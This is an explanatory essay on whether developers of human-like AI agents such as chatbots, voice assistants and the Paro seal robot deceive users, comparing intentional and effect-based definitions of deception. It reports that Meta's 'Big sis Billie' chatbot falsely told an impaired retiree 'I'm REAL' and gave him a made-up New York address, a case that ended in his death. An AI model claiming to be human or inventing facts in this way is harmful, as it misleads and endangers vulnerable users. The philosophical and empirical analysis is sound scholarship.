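# Deception by the developers of human-like artificial agents, and user trust

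## Human-like artificial agents, their developers, and what it means to deceive

Human-like artificial agents are robots and computer programs that act with some autonomy and present human traits, such as speech, a face, a personality or displays of feeling. Examples include voice assistants like Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, chatbots like ChatGPT, companion programs like Replika, and social robots like Pepper, which has a stylised human body. The developers of an agent are anyone who designs, trains, builds or markets it. People who use these agents sometimes believe false things about them, for instance that a human is writing the replies or that the machine is fond of the user. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers disagree about whether developers are deceiving users in such cases, and about when such deception is permissible.

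A death in New Jersey in March 2025 raises most of the points in dispute. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed it for the news agency Reuters from chat transcripts and interviews with the family. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by the social media company Meta. The exchange was about a thousand words long and soon turned flirtatious. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for an address, it gave him one in New York, with a door code. He set off for the train in the dark with a suitcase, fell near a car park, and died after three days on life support.

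Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI, but not prominently. A line at the top of the conversation stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, while the profile picture carried a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The company's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict bots from telling users that they were real people. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed this. Wongbandue's daughter thinks that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot had not answered as it did. She cannot know that, but he asked for the address only after the chatbot's reassurance, which supports her view. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta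 AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the death as a direct consequence of the chatbot's outputs. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated and adds little to the Reuters account.

Whether Meta deceived Wongbandue depends on what counts as deception, and above all on whether somebody has to intend the false belief. As far as anyone has reported, no employee wrote the sentence "I'm REAL" or wanted this particular man to believe it. A language model generated it, under rules that did not forbid it. The answer also depends on what standard applies to developers. People forgive much flattery and pretence in one another, and it is unclear whether a company that builds a flattering machine should get the same allowance or a smaller one. If disclosure, which means telling users that they are dealing with a machine and not a human, is enough to remove the deception,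 Meta could point to its two notices. One contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosure makes much difference, because most people who use AI companions probably already know that they are not human, and some, like Wongbandue, will misunderstand anyway.

Before chatbots of this kind existed, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) examined deception from the software developer's standpoint in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*. They asked what deception is and when it is permissible for a developer to be deceptive in building a computer artefact. They also asked whether developers use deception to gain people's trust, whether trust is warranted when it comes from technological "enchantment" (roughly, being captivated by an impressive device), and how deception involving artificial agents differs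 from deception among humans alone. The three write on the ethics of computing and are based at Sacred Heart University, the University of Missouri–St Louis and Bemidji State University.

Although the machine talks to the user, one reason to attribute deception to its developers is that philosophers usually define deception partly by what the deceiver believes and intends. Whether a machine believes or intends anything is disputed, but nobody doubts that developers do. The same three researchers made a similar argument two years later. In *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) examined the publicity around an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole. They accepted that computing systems make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options. But they argued that an ethical decision has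 to be part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise, and concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the simulated robot had made any ethical decisions.

### Lying, deceiving and trying to deceive

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, although everyday speech largely treats them as the same, and the difference matters a good deal with machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. Lying therefore requires words, or a conventional substitute such as a nod, but it does not have to succeed. A girl who tells her friend that she has no homework, knowing that she has, is lying even if the friend sees through her. Nor does the statement have to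 be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his interrogators, and the comrade turns out to be hiding there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the comrade is.

"Deceive", by contrast, is a success verb, meaning that you have deceived someone only if they come to hold a false belief as a result. You can do this without words. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday, and an unmarried person can deceive strangers by wearing a wedding ring. You can also deceive someone with true statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him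 the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying.

Human-like cues, the features of appearance, speech or behaviour that prompt people to attribute human traits to a system, mostly work without any false statement. Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, a history of AI and illusion, opens with Google's demonstration of Duplex in May 2018. Duplex was a program for making telephone bookings, and Google's chief executive played a recording in which it rang a hair salon. Its synthetic voice paused and hesitated, so as to sound more credible, and the woman at the salon took it for a person. The effect required no claim that the caller was human. (Some critics suspected that Google had doctored the recording. If they were right, the people it misled were the audience of the demonstration.)

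Big sis Billie's claim "I'm REAL" fits the definition of a lie badly, because a lie needs a speaker who believes the statement is false, and it is doubtful that the chatbot believed anything. People can lie through a machine, as when someone types false answers into a bank's cash machine, and a developer who scripted the line "I am a real woman" would presumably be lying to every user who read it. But nobody scripts a language model's output in this way. Perhaps nobody lied to Wongbandue, but somebody may still have deceived him.

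A developer who tries to pass a program off as a person does not deceive users who notice that it is a program. Users can also form false beliefs that no developer was trying to produce. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the media that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person with a claim to rights. Assuming he was wrong, it is hard to imagine that Google had set out to persuade him. Many philosophers would say that Lemoine was misled but not deceived, because deceiving has to be intentional. Others allow that people can deceive inadvertently.

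### The people behind the agent

When one person deceives another, the one who gives the false signal is usually the one who wants it believed. An artificial agent, however, may give users signals that serve the interests of the people behind it. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Cyrano loves Roxane, but he writes his love letters on behalf of Christian, a younger and better-looking man, and Roxane falls in love with a version of Christian who does not exist. Danaher suggests asking of any robot whose motives its signals really serve. Usually they will be those of its designers and manufacturers, although he does not rule out that a sophisticated robot could acquire deceptive goals of its own.

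In the case of Big sis Billie, the evidence points to Meta's interest in keeping people on its platforms. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement with its chatbots. Two people familiar with meetings between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and product managers said he had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These sources are anonymous, and Meta did not comment on the meetings. But Meta did confirm the authenticity of the policy document, which treated romantic overtures as an acceptable part of the product.

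Different people may be responsible for different parts of an agent. Ordinary users make most chatbots on Meta's platforms by customising a template that Meta provides. Billie was unusual because Meta created the persona itself. The person who writes a persona may have different aims from the company that trained the model. The person with the false belief is also not always the user. Duplex called the salon for a customer who wanted a haircut, and the salon's employee, who had never chosen to deal with a machine, formed the false belief about the caller.

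### Why people respond to machines as if they were people

The link between AI and passing for human goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. It rates a computer by how well it convinces human judges that it is human. Fooling people never became the main objective of AI, as Natale points out, but researchers took from Turing the idea that a user's behaviour matters as much as the machine's.

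That behaviour is due in large part to anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits to things that are not human. People readily see faces in random patterns and social meaning in the movements of geometric figures, and a child will explain that her teddy bear is sad. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish anthropomorphism, which people do, from humanlikeness, which is a property of the machine. Developers choose how human-like to make a robot but have less control over how people see it. Some owners even name their robot vacuum cleaners. Developers still influence how people see robots, however. Roboticists study which features make people accept a robot as a social partner, and Nyholm and colleagues describe robots with facial expressions of happiness and anger, introverted or extraverted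 personalities, and even a gender.

The best-known research on these responses is called the Media Equation, or Computers Are Social Actors. It found that people treat a technology as a social actor when it acts like a person. According to the studies Natale reviews, they do this even when they know that a computer is not human. Users say goodnight to voice assistants, for example, knowing that the assistants will not sleep as they do. Some researchers explain this as mindlessness, meaning that people fall back on habits from dealing with other people and overlook how dealing with a machine is different. Natale finds this explanation too rigid, because users also play along deliberately, for example by asking Siri or Alexa whether it is human.

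On either explanation, a person who is polite or affectionate towards a machine does not necessarily hold a false belief about it. The finding also gives reason to doubt that correct information will change how people behave, since they can know what a machine is and still respond to it socially. Babel and colleagues cite people who mourned the loss of robot dogs, and probably few of them had thought the dogs were alive.

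### What the false signal is about

The false beliefs in these cases are about different things. Wongbandue came to believe that there was an apartment in New York with an unlocked door, and that there was a woman who blushed when he wrote to her. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the deceptive signal is about.

External state deception misleads someone about the world outside the agent. Danaher's example is a medical diagnostics robot that gives a patient a false impression of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. The invented New York address would be another example. Danaher finds this kind of deception important in practice but not very puzzling, because the rules that apply to a human who misleads people about their health should apply to the robot too.

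In superficial state deception, the agent signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, a robot may turn its eyes towards a person as if looking at them, although it cannot see. Displays of emotion raise the same worry. Danaher has in mind critics such as Sherry Turkle, who objects that robots that cry, laugh or express concern trick people into thinking a relationship is mutual when it is not. Danaher himself argues that most of these cases should not be called "deception".

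Hidden state deception uses a signal to conceal a capacity or state that the agent does have. The standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away from the user, as a tactful person might, while a concealed camera keeps recording. Critics often group this with superficial state deception as "dishonest anthropomorphism". Danaher objects that each can occur without the other: a robot with a concealed camera may also have eyes that see, and a robot with sightless eyes may have nothing to hide. Some signals are harder to classify, such as "I'm REAL", which falsely signalled that the chatbot was human and thereby helped to conceal that it was a program.

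### Trust

False signals matter partly because people who trust the source act on them. Trusting an agent roughly means relying on it without checking. Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy the agent is, and a person can feel a great deal of unwarranted trust. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore gives appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the aim of design. Agents that converse in ordinary language make this harder, because they can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they have shown any competence. Warmth between people is often some evidence of goodwill, but a developer can add it to a program without changing anything else about how the program treats its users. This is why the question Grodzinsky and colleagues asked about enchantment has no easy answer. Trust can also be misplaced without deception,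 as when a user relies on a confidently worded answer that is simply an error.

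## The view that deception requires an intention to produce false beliefs

Philosophers who would say that Blake Lemoine was misled about LaMDA, but not deceived, are using an intentional definition of deception. One of these philosophers, Thomas Carson (2010), defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The psychologists Zuckerman and colleagues (1981) had defined it as an act intended to foster in another person a belief that the deceiver considers false. Carson's definition requires the attempt to succeed, while the earlier one also counts failed attempts, which suits researchers who study how people behave while lying.

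Grodzinsky and colleagues are closer to Carson, because their stated main interest is "an intentional, successful attempt by developers to deceive users". In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had already complained that research too often concentrated on artificial agents and the people who encounter them after release. They held that the humans who design and deploy the agents are crucial to any discussion of trust.

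The dictionary defines deception more simply, as causing someone to believe what is false, and the faults of this definition show why philosophers added intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a white object that looks red in a certain light would be deceiving people. Steffi would also be deceiving Paul when she tells him that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday, because she means the philosopher David Lewis and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

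Developers are constantly in Steffi's position, because with enough users, somebody will misread almost any human-like cue. If every misreading made the developer a deceiver, even the most careful developers would be deceivers, and the accusation would lose most of its force. Under the intentional definition, whether developers deceive depends on what they are trying to make people believe, which they can control.

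### Three conditions

For human-like artificial agents, the intentional definition comes to something like the list below. The list is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of these authors. Where p is a false statement, such as "a person is calling", a developer deceives users about p if:

1. the developer believes that p is false;
2. the developer designs a signal in order to make users believe p; and
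3. users come to believe p because of that signal.

If the recorded call from Google's booking program Duplex to a hair salon was genuine, it met the first and third conditions. Whether the engineers deceived the woman who answered then depends on why they gave the program pauses and hesitations. They deceived her if they wanted her to think she was talking to a person, but only misled her if they just wanted the conversation to run smoothly.

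Requiring the developer to believe that p is false may be too strict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it happens to be dangerous. Carson offers a version of his definition for such cases that only requires the deceiver to lack the belief that p is true. A company would meet this weaker condition if it advertised a companion program that "cares about you" without having any opinion on whether a program could care. Removing the belief condition altogether would go too far, though. A developer who agreed with Lemoine that LaMDA was sentient might have trained it to convince the public. If LaMDA was not sentient, this developer would have spread a false belief while trying to tell people the truth.

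Removing the requirement of a purpose is attractive because nobody has to find out what developers were thinking. *AI Deception* (2023) takes a similar approach to AI systems themselves. It asks whether a system regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs in users, and does so because it is optimising for something other than truth. This is sensible for people trying to reduce risk, who need to know how a system affects users' beliefs before philosophers agree on whether it has goals. But the test doesn't show what the developers chose to do, so it can't distinguish a system designed to mislead users from one that misleads them in the same way by accident.

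Without the requirement of success, the definition would be close to Zuckerman and colleagues'. One advantage is that two developers who do the same thing for the same reason would get the same verdict, even if one happens to have users who are harder to fool. But people who believed nothing false would then count as deceived. It seems better to keep the requirement and say that attempted deception can be wrong too, much as attempted theft is.

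People can also deceive someone by sustaining a false belief that the person already holds, so the list should include this. One version of Carson's definition covers causing someone to "persist in believing" something false. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies of how people with dementia respond to robots. In one, a woman asked about Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, "Is this child a seal?" Her son or daughter replied by asking whether she knew where it had come from, and she guessed somewhere cold. The reply contained no false statement, but if she already thought that Paro was a seal, it probably helped her to go on thinking so. A chatbot that answers "Are you real?" with a joke could have the same effect.

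The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that someone who intentionally allows another person to acquire or keep a false belief deceives by omission. On this view, developers can deceive by leaving things alone. The gap in Meta's rules that let its chatbots claim to be real people is not deception on the three conditions, because leaving something out of a rulebook is not designing a signal. On Chisholm and Feehan's view it could be, provided that somebody at Meta foresaw that users would believe the claim and decided to let them.

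Some philosophers would narrow the definition by requiring the deceiver to produce the evidence that misleads the other person. In the standard example, Andrew gets Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. On this view, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain or gets him to read somebody else's book about English vampires, but he does if he wrote the book himself. The verdict on brain surgery seems right, but the verdict on somebody else's book is too lenient if Andrew chose it to mislead Ben. The requirement would also be too lenient on a business that licensed another company's chatbot to pass it off as a human employee.

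All three conditions refer to "the developer" as one person. In a company, the engineer who adjusts the voice may want only clarity, while a colleague in marketing may want lonely customers to feel that someone is there. Perhaps no single employee meets every condition. Defenders of the intentional definition then have to say whether a company can have an intention that none of its staff has in full. The definitions of Carson and of Zuckerman and colleagues are about individuals and do not settle this question.

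### Believing and acting as if

Grodzinsky and colleagues also give a much broader formula in the 2015 paper, which says that a machine's behaviour involves deception if it causes someone to "believe or behave as if the machine is human", or as if it belonged to another carbon-based form of life. This formula does not mention intention. It need not contradict the narrow formula, since they may have meant the broad one to cover deception in general and the narrow one to pick out the part that interested them. The words "or behave as if" are more of a problem, because they would make deception possible where nobody believes anything false.

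People often act as if a machine were alive without believing that it is, as when users say goodnight to voice assistants. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, mention drivers who coax their cars to start, and quote the philosopher Slavoj Žižek on people who know very well that a thing is an inanimate object but still act as if they believed it was living. People with dementia do this too. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, one person said of a robot cat, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" Another sang to Paro and told it "I love you", but also remarked on its batteries while scratching its tummy. Both people would count as deceived under the broad formula, but not under the three conditions.

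Behaviour can be useful evidence of what someone believes, because researchers cannot observe beliefs directly and someone with severe dementia may be unable to report them. Some behaviour is also hard to explain without a false belief. When a baby-like robot called Hiro began to cry, one woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it. A member of staff thought that she was checking its nappy, and staff had treated the robot like a human baby when they introduced it. This is fairly good evidence that she believed it was a baby, though not proof. But the behaviour should not be treated as the deception itself, because then a grandfather who pours tea for a doll would count as deceived.

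Wang and colleagues also found that people's views changed. One participant recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it purred and seemed to breathe. A single user may therefore meet the third condition only some of the time. Most of the evidence comes from researchers and carers describing what they saw, not from the people with dementia themselves.

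### Paro

Philosophers and roboticists have debated deception in Paro more than in most robots. The engineer Takanori Shibata invented it as a therapeutic robot, chiefly for older people with dementia. It has fur, responds to being stroked or hit, cries out like a seal, and moves its tail and blinks to express "emotions". Its charger looks like a baby's dummy and plugs into its mouth.

The argument arose from principles for robotics written in 2010 at a meeting sponsored by two British research councils. Under the fourth principle, robots must not be designed "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. In *Vulnerable users*, Collins (2017) objected that the principle does not define "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature", and concluded that it was misleading as a whole. She also argued that developers of animal-like robots do not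 intend to convince users that the robots are alive.

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, were also sceptical about how the principle applies. They argue that deception requires intentionally creating false beliefs, and that a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal. By this standard Paro is not deceptive, because it can comfort people without anyone having to make them believe it is a real seal.

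Several facts support this verdict. According to Sharkey and Wood, Paro's European distributors require buyers to take training, which tells them to present it as a "seal robot" and not to refer to it as a real animal. The robot needs recharging and makes a slight whirring noise. One of the two researchers watched a man with dementia enjoy himself with Paro, talk about pets he had owned, and tell it, "whoever made you was very clever". Some philosophers also hold that you cannot intend to do something you do not expect to succeed at. If they are right, a manufacturer that expects its customers to know what they are buying cannot intend to make them believe that it is a seal. But the customer is usually not the person who uses Paro. Staff receive the training, and what residents are told about the robot depends on them.

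In a passage that Sharkey and Wood quote, the philosopher Robert Sparrow writes that people's relationships with robot pets depend on "mistaking, at a conscious or unconscious level, the robot for a real animal". The man who complimented Paro's maker is a counterexample, at least at the conscious level, and "unconscious" mistakes are difficult to test for. A randomised trial with 40 residents of a retirement home also gives some reason to doubt Sparrow's claim. Residents who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities, and residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's real dog. If Paro worked only by passing for an animal, one might expect a real animal to do at least as well. This is weak evidence, however, since a dog may be less willing to sit still.

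The computer scientists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey accept that Paro's makers never meant anyone to take it for an actual seal. They still call it deceptive, because its appearance and behaviour give some people the illusion that it can feel or think. They reject the intentional definition because they would judge deception by what the deceived person believes, not by what the deceiver wanted. They are also concerned with a different false belief, that Paro has feelings, whereas Sorell and Draper ask whether users think it is a seal.

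These disagreements are separable, because the intentional definition requires the developer to aim at a false belief but does not specify what the belief must be about. Somebody could accept all three conditions and still hold that Paro's makers deceive people, if the makers gave Paro its responses so that users would believe it enjoys being stroked. The makers designed it to express emotions that they presumably do not think it has. They may have wanted people to believe in those emotions, or only to enjoy the display as they might enjoy a puppet. Which they wanted is a question of fact, and Paro's seal shape does not settle it. Sorell and Draper's requirement that users take the robot for a real human or animal therefore needs a separate argument.

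One possible argument is that beliefs about a robot's feelings are too vague to count as false. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, suggests that "liminal" may be the best description of a robot's status, neither living nor simply mechanical. If users see robots this way, it may be unclear which false statement they believe. In one hospital study, a member of staff told a patient called Max that Paro was a social robot and mentioned the sensors in its whiskers. During the session, staff also told him, "I think it likes you." When Paro cooed and looked at him, he cheered and said, "Yes, you like me." It is hard to tell whether he believed this or was joining in a game. If he did believe it, the staff had a large part in that, whatever the manufacturer intended. Wang and colleagues found 13 studies that reported how staff talked about the robots during sessions. Staff kept up the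 illusion of life in five and explained the machine truthfully or stayed neutral in eight, and in some studies they did both.

The vagueness argument works less well for chatbots, because they can make definite statements, such as "I missed you today." Under Sorell and Draper's requirement, a user who knew that a companion program was a machine but believed that it had missed her would not be deceived, even if the developer had written the line to make her believe that. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that intention is what matters, since the developer's intention is clear.

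### Intention and blame

Suppose two companies release assistants with the same warm voice, and some elderly users of each think a person is speaking. One company tested twenty voices to find the one that best convinced people of this. The other chose the voice because people with hearing loss understood it well. The users' false beliefs are the same, but most people would blame the companies differently. The intentional definition explains why, since only the first company intended people to believe something false.

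The companies will probably also behave differently once somebody points out the misunderstanding. The company that didn't intend it can add an explanation without giving up anything it wanted, while the company that did would be undoing its own work. Knowing what a developer intended therefore helps us predict what it will do next, as well as assign blame for what has already happened.

Sorell and Draper go further, arguing that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver's motive is to manipulate someone into doing something that serves the deceiver's interests. This would excuse much of the deception in dementia care. Wang and colleagues mention a man who told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. He deceived her intentionally, but for her sake. The same reasoning is riskier when applied to a company that sells comfort. A developer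 may sincerely want to ease loneliness and also want customers to renew their subscriptions, but the company's interests and the customer's coincide only while the comfort is worth the money.

A common objection to the intentional definition is that it excuses careless developers. Its defenders can reply that the definition only implies that these developers are not deceivers. A developer who ignores a foreseeable misunderstanding may still be negligent, and owe the user an apology or compensation. Calling the developer a deceiver adds the false charge that they set out to mislead. This is a good reply ethically, but in practice it depends on whether anybody holds developers accountable for negligence, and some statutes on undisclosed bots require intent.

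### Comfort and engagement as aims

Few developers want users to hold false beliefs as an end in itself. They want users to feel better or to keep talking, and a developer accused of deception may say that this was all they intended. But a swindler could say the same, since he would be just as happy to get his victim's money without convincing him that a non-existent gold mine is real. The swindler still intends the false belief, because he needs it to get the money, and people who choose a means to an end intend the means as well as the end.

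So it matters whether the false belief is part of the developer's plan or a side effect of it. One test is whether the plan would still succeed if users lost the belief. The man who admired Paro's maker was comforted by Paro although he knew it was a machine, so for him at least the plan worked without a false belief. A romantic chatbot can also entertain people who know it is a program, just as a novel can entertain readers who know it is fiction. By contrast, if a chatbot gets customers to disclose their debts because they think a sympathetic clerk is reading, the plan depends on that false belief.

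Whether a false belief is intended may vary between users of the same product. Redmalm et al., in *Robot Dilemmas*, observe that correcting a patient's false belief about a robot animal can be understood as working against the robot's intended purpose. If that is so for some patients, then a carer who keeps quiet to preserve the effect relies on the false belief and intends it to continue. It does not follow that the manufacturer intended it. Collins (2016) proposes in a doctoral thesis that robots modelled on animals could bring benefits through mechanisms comparable to those of animal-assisted therapy. These might include touch, or having something to look after, and neither obviously requires the patient to think that the robot is alive.

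Imagining the plan without the false belief shows whether the plan depends on it, but not whether the developer knew that it did, and the intentional definition requires this knowledge. Suppose a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that holds users' attention longest. That version does well because it gives some users the impression that a real person is writing to them, but nobody at the company has looked into why. The false belief helps produce the engagement the company wants, but no one has chosen it as a means, so on the intentional definition the company is not deceiving anybody. If an analyst later discovers the reason and the company keeps the version because of it, the company begins to deceive its users under this definition, even though the chatbot has not changed.

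Defenders can accept this change of verdict, since a company that knows the reason is making a different choice from one that doesn't. They should worry more that, under this definition, a company can avoid the charge of deception by not finding out. They could answer that deliberately avoiding the knowledge is as bad as having it, but this would extend the definition beyond Carson's wording. Reuters' reporting on Meta does not resolve the matter, since it does not show that anyone at the company kept Big sis Billie's claims because users believed them.

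## The view that users can be deceived without anyone intending it

Under the effect-based definition, deception occurs when a system's design leads someone to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the intentional definition, a company can avoid the charge of deception by never asking why users like its chatbot, however many of them take the program for a person. The effect-based definition removes this incentive to stay ignorant. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, defend it against people who argue that social robots deceive no one because their makers did not intend to. They do so partly because they think people have to recognise deception before they can prevent the harm it does.

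### From the deceiver to the deceived

Sharkey and Sharkey start from the person who holds the false belief. A woman who thinks a robot cares about her is equally mistaken whether its designers wanted her to think so or only wanted to entertain her. She may also act on the belief in the same way, for example by telling the robot things she would not want a company to know. If we are concerned with her situation, the designers' intentions seem irrelevant, and Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that she is deceived in both cases.

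The philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* supports the view that users can be deceived without anyone intending it. Bok requires intention for lying but not for deception. People often say false things in good faith because they are misinformed, tired, inarticulate or even delusional, and on Bok's view they may still deceive their listeners. Marketing for a toy robot called Cozmo, for example, said it had "real emotions". A shop assistant who believed this and repeated it would not be lying, but the customer would be no better off than if the assistant had lied. Carson could reply that the assistant misinformed the customer without deceiving anyone. Ordinary English allows both descriptions, so Bok's cases show only that the effect-based definition is a possible use of the word, not that it is the right one.

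Deception in animals also supports this view, since a moth can hardly intend anything. The black form of the peppered moth has become the most common form in polluted areas, where predators find it harder to see. The viceroy butterfly, which Sharkey and Sharkey describe as palatable, has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Other animals feign death or lure predators away from their nests. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis call this "functional deception", because it comes from evolution rather than intention.

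These examples are good evidence that deception does not require an intention, but they do not show that a false belief is enough for deception. The moth's colour spread because predators overlooked the moths that had it, so the misleading effect explains why the signal is there. No such effect explains why a white object looks red in a certain light. A functional definition would therefore cover fewer cases than the effect-based one. It would still cover a company whose most engaging chatbot succeeds because some users take it for a person. Their false belief explains why that version is on sale, even if nobody at the company knows this.

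Therapy dolls are a fuller test of the effect-based definition. Some carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to stimulate memories of a rewarding role in life and to give them something to talk about. The manufacturers designed these dolls as children's toys. According to research that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, many recipients believe the doll is a living infant, offer it food and are willing to give up their bed to it for the night. Sharkey and Sharkey also mention men who believe that a motionless sex doll is in love with them, a belief its makers probably did not intend to create.

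A carer who gives a care home resident a doll may welcome her false belief that it is a baby, so someone might have intended that belief. If she instead picks up a doll that a visiting grandchild left behind and makes the same mistake, many people would say that she is deceived, in the sense that people's eyes can deceive them, but few would say that the toy manufacturer deceived her.

Part of the dispute arises because "deceived" can describe someone who has a false belief, while "deceiver" is an accusation. Sharkey and Sharkey mostly claim that a deception has occurred, and they discuss separately whether it is wrong and who is responsible. Carson was defining what a deceiver does. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and the remaining dispute is about when a developer deserves the accusation.

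### A false belief that the developer can foresee

Unlike the toy manufacturer, the developer of a robot that says "I love you" can easily predict the misunderstanding. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, begins with users who know little about robotics and probably misunderstand what a robot can do. His examples are conversational systems for elderly people and toy robots for children, whose users tend to exaggerate a machine's abilities anyway. As Sharkey and Sharkey report his argument, a machine that says "I love you" necessarily involves deception, because it lacks the mental state that the words express. Its developers may have wanted only to comfort or amuse people, in which case the deception is "foreseen but not intended".

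The argument assumes that the machine does not love anyone. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also assumes that present robots cannot mean what they say or have feelings for a human. Even so, "necessarily" seems too strong. A child who squeezes a toy to hear it say "I love you", and laughs, may not believe it. The signal is false because the toy lacks the mental state, but under the effect-based definition there is no deception unless somebody believes the signal.

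Matthias's phrase recalls the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a sufficiently important good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life.

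A developer could use the doctrine of double effect to argue that the aim was to comfort users and that their false belief was a side effect, but this would not settle whether the developer deceived them. The doctrine is about what people may do, not how to describe what they did. If a doctor gives morphine to relieve pain and the dose is fatal, the doctor has killed the patient, although nobody would call it murder. The dispute over the word "deceive" is largely about whether it resembles "kill", which describes a result, or "murder", which also describes a state of mind. Under either usage, a developer who foresees a false belief still has to justify causing it.

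The justification may also fail under the doctrine itself, because the false belief may be what provides the comfort, as Sparrow argued about robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that illusions may be what lets social robots help people with dementia. If they are right about a particular user, the false belief is a means to the comfort, and the developer cannot use the doctrine to excuse it. The doctor also has few alternatives to morphine, whereas a developer can usually choose different words. If a companion program comforts people just as well by saying "Welcome back" as by saying "I missed you", the comfort does not require the false belief and cannot justify it.

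*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), a field study with older adults, classes deception as intentional if the deceiver knows that a feature will raise false expectations, and as unintentional only if the deceiver did not foresee them. This definition of "intentional" is too broad, since a lecturer can foresee that some students will misunderstand a point without intending them to. But a developer who goes ahead knowing what users will believe has chosen to let them believe it, and has less of an excuse than one who never thought of it.

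### Beliefs that users would hold if they knew more

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also avoids the question of intention, by comparing what a user believes with what she would believe under better conditions. He wanted a standard that covers true but misleading statements and does not depend on the mental states of a machine or its makers. He also did not want officials or companies to decide which beliefs are rational. A system built to promote rational beliefs might, for example, conceal the side effects of vaccines from people predicted to overreact.

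Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". She is in these conditions when she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it. The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because she may still reason badly and some relevant information may not be public.

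The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether a human is writing the messages. Let *p* be the probability that a user gives to "yes" before she reads a statement, *p′* the probability she gives to it afterwards, and *q* the probability that she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The statement misleads her if

|*p′* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|.

Suppose a user of Big sis Billie thinks there is a 50% chance that Billie is a real woman. The chatbot writes "I'm REAL", and her estimate rises to 90%. If she had read everything that Meta and journalists have published about the persona, and had thought it over, her estimate would have been 2%. The statement has moved her from 48 to 88 percentage points away from that better-informed estimate, so it counts as deceptive if it tends to have this effect. This test doesn't require knowing what the language model believed or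 what anyone at Meta wanted, because all three probabilities are beliefs of the user. Researchers could in principle measure them by questioning people before and after they read the chatbot's messages, and again after giving them the information and time to think. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

The definition also applies to true statements. A sales chatbot might truthfully tell a customer that a car has won a safety award, without mentioning that a more credible organisation gave its award to a competitor. If the customer becomes more confident that the car is the safest choice, and the full information would have made her less confident, the statement is deceptive.

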